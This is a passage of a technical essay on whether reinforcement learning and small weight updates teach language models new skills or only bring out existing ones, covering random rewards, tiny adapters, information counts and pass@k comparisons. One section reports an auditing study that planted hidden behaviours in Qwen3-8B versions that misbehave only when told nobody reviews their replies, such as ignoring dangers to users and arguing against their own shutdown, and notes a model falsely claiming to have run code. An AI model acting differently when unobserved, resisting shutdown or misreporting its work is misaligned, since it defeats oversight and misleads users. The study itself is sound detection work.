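Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the format may explain most of the gain from some of their single problems, and a large part of the gain from the full set. They found that the sail problem gave an improvement beyond the effect of format. Shao and colleagues gained 13.8 points by rewarding boxed answers, but the gain disappeared when they withheld the reward from answers containing Python. The format reward seems to have worked partly by encouraging code, so the 13.8 points probably don't measure the effect of format alone.

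### What true rewards add

These explanations can all be partly right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues still attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and say these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". A gain of 20 points or more on MATH-500 is therefore poor evidence that training taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B any mathematics.

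Some gains from true rewards do require information about correctness. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic from the end of its main pretraining, when it scored 2.5%. True rewards produced an average gain of 79.5 points, and random rewards only 4.3. This doesn't settle whether the true rewards taught arithmetic or selected a method the model had already learned in pretraining. But a much earlier version of the model gained just 0.4 points from true rewards, so the pretraining in between must have supplied something that the rewards could not.

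Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7.7 points more from true rewards than from random rewards, but this difference can't be treated as the amount the model learned, because the two runs improved in different ways. With true rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that it was learning something new.

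Random rewards are still a useful control, and the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including them. If they produce most of the gain, the result is weak evidence of what the true rewards taught. If they produce almost none over many runs, the model needed information about which answers were right, though possibly only a few bits.

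## How small a change to the weights is enough

Random rewards test how much a gain depends on the training signal. Researchers can also restrict what training can change. If a model gets much better at mathematics when training can adjust only 13 numbers, nearly everything its solutions require must have come from elsewhere, most likely the base model.

### The change as a message

So far Alice has sent labels or scores, and Bob has repeated her training. She could instead send him the change in the weights. Bob then needs only the base model and a fixed recipe for turning her message into new weights. The length of the message is the update size.

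If Alice's change fits into n bits, her training put at most n bits of information into the weights, even if the rewards or demonstrations contained more.

The count has to be in bits rather than parameters, because a single number with enough digits could encode a textbook. The recipe also must not contain the skill. Suppose it included added weights that someone had trained on mathematics, and multiplied them by a number from Alice. She could switch the skill on by sending a 1 instead of a 0, but the skill would have come from the recipe.

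### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA leaves this matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 × r) and A (r × 4,096). The number r is the *rank*, and the added matrices together are the *adapter*. At rank 1, A measures how strongly the input points in one direction, and B adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that strength. This takes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

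Thinking Machines compared training every weight with training adapters of rank 1 to 512, trying several learning rates for each. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, rank 1 did as well as full training. The main runs used Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen's developers had pretrained their models on data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Later runs with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems gave the same result. Models trained either way began to backtrack and check their work.

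In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, as if the adapters were running out of capacity.

Both results are consistent with the bit count. At 2 bits each, the rank-1 adapter's 3 million parameters can hold about 6 million bits, or 19 times the 320,000 that the rewards could supply. But rank 1 was not a severe test, because an adapter of that size could store a new million-bit skill as easily as a ten-bit choice among existing skills.

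In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis tested whether more detailed rewards need larger adapters. Qwen3-1.7B was trained with one score per answer, one per reasoning step, or one per token from a larger teacher model. A rank-1 adapter matched full training in every case. Gernitis concludes that the adapter size needed depends on the stability of training, not on the information in the reward.

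The experiment is too small to support that. Each run had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or fewer than 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about a million parameters, which can store roughly 2 million bits, so even a score on every token would barely have used that capacity. The test set also had only 100 problems.

*Structure Over Scale*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that raising an adapter's rank past a threshold can make reinforcement learning collapse beyond recovery. If a larger adapter does worse, the cause may therefore be unstable training rather than a limit on information.

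Percentages can make an update look smaller than it is. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a rank-32 adapter trained on 100 problems matched models trained by reinforcement learning while modifying 0.27% to 0.49% of the parameters. In a model with seven billion weights, 0.3% is 21 million weights, so the use of only 100 problems is better evidence of elicitation than the percentage.

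### Thirteen trained numbers

LoRA can't go below rank 1, which still means millions of numbers for a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA that can go down to one. It works as follows:

1. For each weight matrix W, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by how strongly W connects them. TinyLoRA keeps the top two pairs and never changes them.
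2. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, remixes these directions with a small trainable matrix R. The new weights are W + UΣRVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ their strengths. With two pairs, R has four entries.
3. TinyLoRA doesn't train R directly. It draws fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, and sets R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …. Training adjusts only the multipliers v. With a single random matrix, one number sets how far W moves in one random direction.
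4. Several weight matrices share the same multipliers. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices of this kind, seven in each of 28 layers, so one multiplier for every group of up to 16 gives 13 in total.

Each number takes 16 bits, so 13 numbers take 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Bob can calculate the directions from the base model and generate the random matrices from a shared seed. Neither adds any information about the task beyond what the base model contains.

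Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by policy gradient, adjusting only 13 numbers. They made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, which produced 90,000 rewards. At one bit per reward, those could supply up to 90,000 bits, but 13 numbers of 16 bits each can hold at most 208. Restricting the update therefore gives an upper limit more than 400 times lower than counting rewards does.

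With reinforcement learning, the model scored 91% when 13 parameters were trained and 95% when 120 were. Supervised fine-tuning of the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

They explain this by the difference described earlier, that all the bits in a reward concern success while most of the bits in a demonstration don't. A model that learns by imitation has to fit the demonstrations' wording and layout as well as their method, and a tiny adapter can't store all of that.

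That is plausible, but the comparison changed both the training method and the source of the text. In reinforcement learning the model trained on its own answers, while in supervised fine-tuning it trained on solutions from the dataset, which it might have phrased differently. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers on the model's own correct answers would show whether the reward or the source of the text makes the difference.

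Supervised elicitation can therefore need only a few examples and still work badly when training is limited to a tiny adapter. Eight solutions were enough to recover most of a password-locked model's mathematical ability, but that experiment didn't limit the trained parameters to a few bytes.

### Two starting scores for one model

The gain from training 13 numbers depends on the starting score, and Morris and colleagues give two different starting scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. In their text, the model scores 76% before training, which makes the gain 15 points. In their table of results on several benchmarks, it scores 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems, a gain of 3.6 points.

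The paper doesn't explain the difference. In the table, 76.0% is the score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the text may give the wrong model's score. The 88.2% comes from earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, who trained base models, so it may be the score of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning. Different prompts could also account for the gap, since prompt format alone can change a Qwen model's score a lot.

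If the model really started the GSM8K runs at 88.2%, supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers made it worse, while reinforcement learning improved it slightly.

GSM8K also leaves little room for improvement, so harder tests are more informative. For the harder tests, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the model they label Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average also includes GSM8K and two other benchmarks.

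| Trained numbers | Size at 16 bits each | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 208 bits | 74.6 | 16.0 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 76.6 | 16.7 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 15 gigabytes | 78.2 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

At face value, the table shows that 208 bits produced two thirds of the average gain from full training, and 3,136 bits produced 87% of it. But the first and last rows are also Zeng and colleagues' figures. If they describe the base version, the table compares two different models, and some of the ten points credited to 13 numbers may come from the instruction tuning that Qwen's developers had already done.

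### The experiment repeated on other models

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, reran TinyLoRA on ten models and reported the base, instruct and mathematics versions separately. The Qwen2.5 models kept much of the gain from full training with a handful of trained parameters, so mislabelled baselines can't explain the whole effect. The Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models changed little.

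Morris and colleagues had seen a milder form of this difference. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. The researchers point out that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A few bytes may therefore be enough to bring out habits and remembered answers that other model families lack, as with random rewards.

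When they trained four numbers or fewer, Kulkarni and colleagues could also replace the policy gradient with Bayesian optimization. In this method, a program sets the numbers, counts how many problems in a random batch the model solves, fits a smooth curve to all the scores so far, and uses the curve to choose the next setting. It matched or beat reinforcement learning at these sizes.

One comparison scored both methods on *greedy* answers, in which the model always takes its most likely next token. Averaged over the models with seven or eight billion weights, Bayesian optimization passed reinforcement learning's final score after about 2,000 attempts, while reinforcement learning used 101,000. The comparison favours Bayesian optimization, which trained on greedy answers, while reinforcement learning had to train on sampled ones. Reinforcement learning also hardly improved some of the models,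 so its score on those was easy to beat. Still, 2,000 pass-or-fail scores carry at most 2,000 bits, and they were enough to find a setting that worked for a Qwen model that made large gains.

### Choosing the parameters at random

TinyLoRA moves each matrix along its own strongest directions, which may be unusually good places to make a small change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead trains parameters picked at random. Training 10 to 100 of them could close up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning, but closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. As the number of trained parameters grows, the share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and then leveling off.

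At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take 1,600 bits and 10,000 take 20 kilobytes. Bob can use the seed to work out which parameters they are.

The result is more informative because the parameters were chosen at random. Training a hundred random parameters out of billions explores only a thin slice of the possible weight settings. If nearly every such slice contains a setting that brings out the skill, such settings must be very common near the base model. A skill that depended on one precise arrangement of millions of weights would almost never turn up in a random slice. The paper presents its parameter counts as upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer.

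### Bits per parameter

Donoway and colleagues report that a small adapter starts to lag behind full fine-tuning after absorbing about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would therefore start to lag after about 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and more than a million in teaching.

Adapters struggle at fewer bits per parameter when the task is easier, so storage can't be the only limit. If it were, they should fall behind at the same number of bits per parameter on every task. An adapter at 0.01 bits per parameter is also almost empty by the 2-bit standard. A change may need a minimum number of parameters to reach the right parts of the network, even when specifying the change takes only a few bits. Elicitation would then hit this minimum while EDL was still low.

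The thresholds are therefore not capacities, and a researcher can't classify a training run from a single value of bits per parameter. A run at 0.005 could be elicitation, or teaching with an adapter far larger than it needed. To tell which, the researcher has to shrink the adapter until performance drops and calculate bits per parameter at that size. Donoway and colleagues present the thresholds as experimental observations and say that the thresholds' theoretical basis and exact values remain open.

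### Kilobytes, megabytes and gigabytes

Adapters are only one way to write down a change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. They compared programs that contain a compressed prompt, programs that contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them when run, and programs that contain finished adapter weights. Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest.

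This puts examples, parameters and prompts on one scale, and the programs are short for modest targets. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

The researchers needed much longer programs to get the best score they could from a model that had only been pretrained. Olmo3-7B reached its maximum of 67.6% on GSM8K with about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). SmolLM3 reached its maximum of 58.4% with 5 × 10^10 bits (about 6.2 gigabytes). After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference to either model, and SmolLM3 reached 82.8%.

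The 6.2 gigabytes come to about 16 bits for each of SmolLM3's weights, the size of a complete new copy of the model. Describing how to rerun the training can take far less information than storing the new weights. If the model learned from the researchers' own training set, the examples and the exact recipe would fit into about 4 megabytes, so the shortest program is probably at least a thousand times shorter than the one the researchers measured.

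A few megabytes is still several hundred to several thousand times as much as a kilobyte, which is a problem for anyone who assumes that a latent skill takes little information to elicit. Suppose a task would take 10^12 bits to describe from scratch and 10^7 with a base model's help. There is good reason to call the skill latent, because the model already holds 99.999% of the information. But the model still lacks 10 million bits, which is a good reason to say that someone has to teach it.

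Vergara-Browne and colleagues take the first view. They argue that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. But the developers of both models included the training problems for GSM8K and the instruction-following benchmark in post-training, which may explain part of the drop in program length. This training could have taught the models these tasks instead of making existing skills easier to reach.

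### Comparing a model with controls

Since no fixed number of parameters separates elicitation from teaching, comparing models may be safer. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) uses this comparison to look for behaviours a model shows only in rare circumstances. The auditor fine-tunes a random fraction of the parameters on examples of the suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and scores how strongly the model then shows it on new prompts. The auditor divides this score by the score after training all the parameters, to correct for behaviours that are hard to learn in any case. The auditor then repeats the procedure on a control model thought not to have the behaviour, or on the same model with examples of unrelated behaviours.

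The researchers built five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their replies. For example, one ignored obvious dangers to the user, and another argued against its own shutdown. Ten prompting attacks brought out the bad behaviour no more often in these models than in control models. When the researchers trained 5% of the parameters, each of the five picked up its hidden behaviour faster than its control.

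The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. Training only 5% of the adapter's parameters produced this behaviour 64% as strongly as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the model had never done in an extensive search of prompts.

The fraction of parameters trained has to fall within a range, which was roughly 3% to 25% depending on the behaviour. Below that range no model learned anything, and above it every model learned everything. Training a fraction within the range still meant changing millions of parameters. These updates are enormous compared with TinyLoRA's, so the evidence comes entirely from the difference between the model and its control.

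The paper doesn't estimate how often the method would give false alarms or miss a real behaviour. An auditor also needs examples of the behaviour in advance, though examples of a closely related behaviour can be enough. On seven models built by another team, the researchers trained on related behaviours instead of the hidden ones and could still tell the models from an unaltered Qwen3-14B. They had chosen those seven because the hidden behaviour showed clearly, so subtler cases may be harder.

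If a model learns a behaviour faster than a control model, the two differ, but not always in the way the auditor suspects. A model may learn to produce dishonest citations quickly because it already tended to produce them, or because its earlier training made it easier to change in general. Testing how quickly the same model learns unrelated behaviours helps rule out the second explanation.

### Whether a small update proves elicitation

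A change of 208 bits can't contain a method for reading English and doing arithmetic, so the base model must already have had those abilities. The change could still combine existing abilities in a new way. At the earlier rate of ten bits per stored procedure, 208 bits could specify a chain of 20 procedures that the model had never put together before. A small update is therefore strong evidence that the base model had the component abilities, but weaker evidence that it already had the finished skill.

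A short message can also have a large effect. A 128-bit key opens an encrypted archive of any size, and the contents are useless without it. Similarly, a few bytes could turn a model that fails at a dangerous task into one that succeeds. Those bytes would still be hard to guess, since 208 bits have 2^208 possible settings. People can find a good setting only with feedback from training or a search about which settings are better.

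Searching can add bits that the headline figure leaves out. If Alice keeps the best of 1,024 seeds for the random matrices, naming that seed adds ten bits to her message. She doesn't have to send the learning rate, because the receiver isn't repeating the training. But if she chooses it by comparing test scores, the choice gives her some information about the test answers. Morris and colleagues reported the best of seven learning rates at each size, which adds at most 2.8 bits of this kind. They averaged over three seeds instead of picking one. A few extra bits hardly matter against 208, but they could matter when only one number is trained. Training one number raised the GSM8K score by about 4 points, and the whole message is only 16 bits.

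Even when the training signal is small, the weights could store the results of an enormous computation, as AlphaGo Zero's could. A small update rules this out, because thirteen numbers can't hold those results, however long the search for them took. This holds only if the recipe for turning the base model into the tuned one needs little computation. A short program that trains a model for months could produce almost anything, so its length alone is little evidence of what the base model knew.

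Failing to find a small update is much weaker evidence than finding one, as with short programs. Morris and colleagues would have needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to reach the same score on the same model and task with supervised fine-tuning alone. Bits can also go unused. In tests on a 3-billion-weight model, training numbers stored with 32 bits each worked better than training twice as many stored with 16. This suggests that training needed the precision, though Bob might not need every digit of the result. Rounding the trained numbers until the score drops would give a tighter count. Running the same training on earlier checkpoints of the base model would show when in pretraining a change this small first becomes enough.

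## Comparing models when each gets many attempts

A small update suggests that the base model already had most of what a skill requires. Researchers can check this more directly by letting the base model try each problem many times. If it usually fails on the first attempt but often succeeds at least once in 256 attempts, training may only have raised the probability of correct answers that the base model already gave occasionally, which researchers call *sharpening*.

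### Turning pass rates into bits

If a model has pass rate p on a problem, and training removes all its wrong answers while keeping the correct ones in the same relative proportions, the output shift is exactly log2(1/p) bits. For a pass rate of 1/256, that is 8 bits.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that making a model succeed every time takes a shift of at least log2(1/p) bits, where p is the base model's chance of answering correctly. They split the shift into log2(1/p) bits for giving up the wrong answers and the divergence between the old and new mix of correct ones. The second part is zero only if the mix stays the same. If the base model has four correct solutions and gives each with probability 1/1,024, keeping all four in equal shares takes 8 bits, and settling on one takes 10.

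Trained models seldom succeed every time. Raising the pass rate from p to q takes at least

q × log2(q/p) + (1 − q) × log2((1 − q)/(1 − p)) bits.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this minimum by recording only whether each answer is right or wrong. Discarding the rest of the answer can't make two models easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the right-or-wrong records is never larger than the divergence between the full answers. Raising the pass rate from 1/256 to 50% takes at least 3.0 bits, and raising it from 1/256 to 90% takes at least 6.7. The actual shift is larger if training also changes the wording or style of the answers.

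These bits can be estimated from pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the base model's pass rate on a problem is 1/256, its pass@256 is about 63%. The chance is about the same for any small pass rate p when the model gets 1/p attempts. So if pass@k reaches 63% at k attempts, the pass rate is about 1/k, and making the model solve the problem every time takes about log2(k) bits.

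These bits measure how much the model's output shifted on one problem, not how much information it received, because a single change in the weights can improve the answers to thousands of problems.

### Estimating pass@k from a set of samples

The usual way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. For each of 164 programming problems, they sampled n = 200 programs and counted the number c that passed the unit tests. Their estimate for one problem is

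pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct program. With n = 10 and c = 2, there are 252 groups of five, of which 56 contain no correct program, so the estimate of pass@5 is about 78%.

The estimate based on groups is right on average. Putting the observed pass rate, 2/10, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 67%, but this shortcut gives too low a value on average.

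Pass rates also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. For a model with 679 million weights, Chen, Tworek and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. The higher temperature makes the programs more varied, so a set of 100 is more likely to include a correct one. A bit count calculated from a pass rate therefore describes the model at one temperature.

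### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly using trained versions that other groups had released.

| Task | Models before reinforcement learning | Tests |
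|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Writing code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

For mathematics, the starting models had only been pretrained, and the largest k was 128 or 1,024, depending on the test. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

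The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The number of attempts at which the base model overtakes the trained one is called the *crossover*. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two especially strong trained models were nearly 30% ahead with one attempt but lost their lead as the number of attempts grew.

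Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics. The table shows how its scores changed, in percent, on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
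| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, pass@1 rose mainly on the training problems, and pass@256 kept falling on both sets.

The crossover is less universal than Yue and colleagues' summary suggests. In their comparison of six training algorithms, the base model had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500, and all six trained models scored slightly higher, from 96.4% to 97.4%. The model trained with Reinforce++ also scored slightly higher than the base model on both sets of Omni-MATH problems. If the base model overtakes these trained models at all, it does so beyond 256 attempts.

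The number of attempts during training helps explain why the trained model gained so little at k = 256. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts at each, so 450 steps gave every training problem about 230 attempts. If a problem's pass rate stayed at 1/1,024, those attempts had only a 20% chance of including a success to reinforce. The test gave the base model 256 attempts per problem, slightly more than each problem got in training. Most successes that training could reinforce directly were therefore common enough for the base model to produce in the test too.

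These runs also show how different output shift is from the information in the rewards. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. For those two averages, the formula gives a minimum output shift of about 0.48 bits per problem, or 239 bits over the whole test. (The true minimum is higher if some problems improved more than others.) The same steps produced 153,600 rewards, which could carry up to 153,600 bits. Neither total is the amount the model learned, because the output shift depends on which test problems are included and the reward total depends on how long training lasted.

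### How a model can win at one attempt and lose at fourteen

A trained model can lose its lead over the base model when each gets many attempts, if it has become reliable on some problems but no longer solves others. On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve each 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

With one attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. The trained model's average can never exceed 50%, because it always fails the second problem. The base model's average after k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 48.7% at 13 attempts and 51.2% at 14, so the base model is ahead from 14 attempts on. At 100 attempts it reaches 99.4%.

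Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found a real case much like this. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, a trained model solved 28% with one attempt and 30% with anywhere from two to 1,024. Its base model solved 4% with one attempt, matched the trained model at 128 and reached 40% at 1,024.

In the two-problem example, raising one pass rate from 5% to 90% takes at least 3.4 bits, but lowering the other from 5% to zero takes as little as log2(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, because a model that rarely succeeds barely has to change to stop succeeding. A penalty on this divergence therefore does little to protect rare successes. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty of this kind, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

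Comparing the models problem by problem shows these losses directly. On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues' base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of their results on code, both models could solve 19 problems, only the base model could solve another four, and only the trained model could solve one more.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues made the same comparison for eight pairs of models, using 256 to 8,192 attempts per question. In every pair, the trained model lost more questions than it gained. In the pair with the largest difference, it gained 48 and lost 175, while both models solved 2,388. Other differences, such as 16 gained and 23 lost, are small enough that chance could explain them.

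Less varied answers account for only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly at high k but remained below the base model's.

### Could the base model have written the trained model's answers?

Two models can solve the same problems with different reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They measured this with *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model could predict every token with certainty.

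For two AIME 2024 problems, Yue and colleagues collected 16 answers each from Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version. The trained model's answers had perplexities, measured under the base model, similar to those of the base model's more typical answers. They take this as evidence that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

The perplexity check can rule out answers written in a wholly unfamiliar way, but it could easily miss a new idea. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model would take with probability 1/1,024. That step adds 10 bits of surprise, which raises the average by only 0.01 bits per token. A solution can therefore have low perplexity even if the base model would almost never take the decisive step. The check also covered only two problems, which is too few to support a claim about reasoning in general.

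The repeated attempts are better evidence because they show the base model reaching correct answers by itself, but they don't show that it used the same method as the trained model.

### Learning from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues got a different result for *distillation*, in which a model trains on answers written by a stronger one. They compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, a version trained by reinforcement learning, an instruction-tuned version, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k they tested.

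Distillation doesn't depend on the base model's pass rate. If a model would find a solution only once in a billion attempts, reinforcement learning will almost certainly never produce a success to reward, but a teacher model can write that solution out. Each solution also carries far more information than a pass-or-fail reward.

The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the distilled model and the reinforcement-learning model trained on different data. Wu, Xuan and colleagues ran a closer test by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset of problems, one with supervised fine-tuning on solutions and the other with reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement-learning model scored 40.8% with one attempt, and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning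 model 55.2%.

Across six mathematics tests, fine-tuning never reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. This makes the test itself a less likely explanation for the crossovers. However, a higher pass@k after fine-tuning doesn't prove teaching, because demonstrations can also increase the frequency of answers that the base model gives too rarely to show up in 256 attempts.

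### What Yue and colleagues conclude

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models find correct answers more efficiently but "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". They say the base model's reasoning ability still limits the trained model's.

They also find that the training falls far short of that bound. On the 821 new Omni-MATH problems, the base model's pass@256 exceeded the trained models' pass@1 by 41 to 45 points, depending on the algorithm. Perfect sharpening would have closed that gap without solving any problem the base model hadn't already solved.

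The conclusion applies only to existing methods. On their project page, Yue and colleagues answer the question of whether the paper shows that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the base model with "No, we're not making such a strong claim." They leave open whether larger models and more training data would change the result. The paper suggests better exploration, more training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to go beyond the base model.

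In later slides for NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues limit the conclusion to current methods in the open-source community. They add that a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a much stronger reasoning model from Mistral, showed the same pattern. They also acknowledge that only the trained model solved a few of the problems. The slides are more careful than the project page, which states that the trained model can't solve any problem the base model can't.

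### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model

Li and Liu explain these results with a formula from physics. *Free energy* is a system's energy minus its temperature times its entropy, and physical systems tend towards states where it is low. In Li and Liu's version, a good answer has low energy, and training looks for a model that minimizes

average energy + β × divergence from the base model.

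For reinforcement learning, the energy is the negative of the reward, and β sets the strength of the divergence penalty. The best solution is the reweighting by e^(reward/β) described earlier. With a reward of 1 for success and β = 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. This raises a pass rate of 1/256 to about 99%, but a pass rate of one in a million to only 2%. The penalty therefore limits sharpening to answers that aren't much rarer than 1 in 22,000, or about 14 bits.

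Li and Liu fit supervised fine-tuning into the same formula by giving low energy to answers that are more common in the demonstrations than in the base model. Either way, training mostly reweights answers the base model already produces, unless the good answers come from a source other than its ordinary samples, such as a stronger model or a search.

But Yue and colleagues used no penalty in most of their runs, so it can't explain those results. Even the weak penalty they tried, with β = 0.001, would allow the odds to rise by a factor of e^1,000, which is no limit in practice. The main limit in these runs was that the model could learn only from answers it sampled.

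Shenfeld and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a model trains on its own answers by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and in each pair only one method also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy while changing the model's outputs much less, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. The difference therefore came from the source of the answers, at least on this task, which suggests that the tiny updates in Morris and colleagues' experiments may be partly due to training on the model's own text.

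Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, policy-gradient training with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the successful model closest to the base model. They note that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of any particular run.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove that if training only multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor of at least one, pass@k can't fall at any k. This ideal reweighting therefore can't produce the crossovers seen in experiments. When a trained model loses problems that its base model could solve, training has done something besides ideal reweighting.

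This likely happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Rewarding a habit that works on common problems, such as always starting with algebra, can make the model less likely to try the drawing or trial and error that occasionally solved a different one. The ideal formula adjusts each problem separately, which real training can't do. So Li and Liu's account is a better explanation of why reinforcement learning adds few new solutions than of why it loses old ones.

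### What counts as within reach

Li and Liu divide behaviours into four groups, of which the first two lie within the base model's *accessible support*, meaning what it can produce on a given budget:

- **Basins** are behaviours that ordinary sampling produces reliably.
- **Tails** are behaviours that are rare in one attempt but turn up in many.
- Behaviours behind **barriers** require a long run of unlikely steps, so sampling whole answers seldom reaches them.
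- **Unsupported** behaviours have no probability under the base model.

Training that makes the first two groups more reliable is elicitation, though with tails it is easy to mistake for teaching. The last group is an idealization, since language models give every string of tokens a nonzero probability.

An example from the project page shows how much the number of attempts matters. Researchers at Nvidia had reported that their model AceReason-Nemotron solved four AIME 2024 problems that its base model failed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues gave the base model more attempts, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 and the fourth after 5,120. What looked like four new abilities at 64 attempts therefore looks like sharpening at 5,120. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a few successes among thousands of attempts could be lucky guesses, although the page gives an example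 of correct reasoning for each problem.

Reinforcement learning is also limited by the number of samples it draws. Yue and colleagues suggest on their project page that training with millions of samples might find a correct answer that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 or 100,000, but would be very unlikely to find one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Making these answers certain would take about 13, 17 and 33 bits, respectively. A tester who gives the base model 1,024 attempts will usually miss all three, even though a large training run might find the first two.

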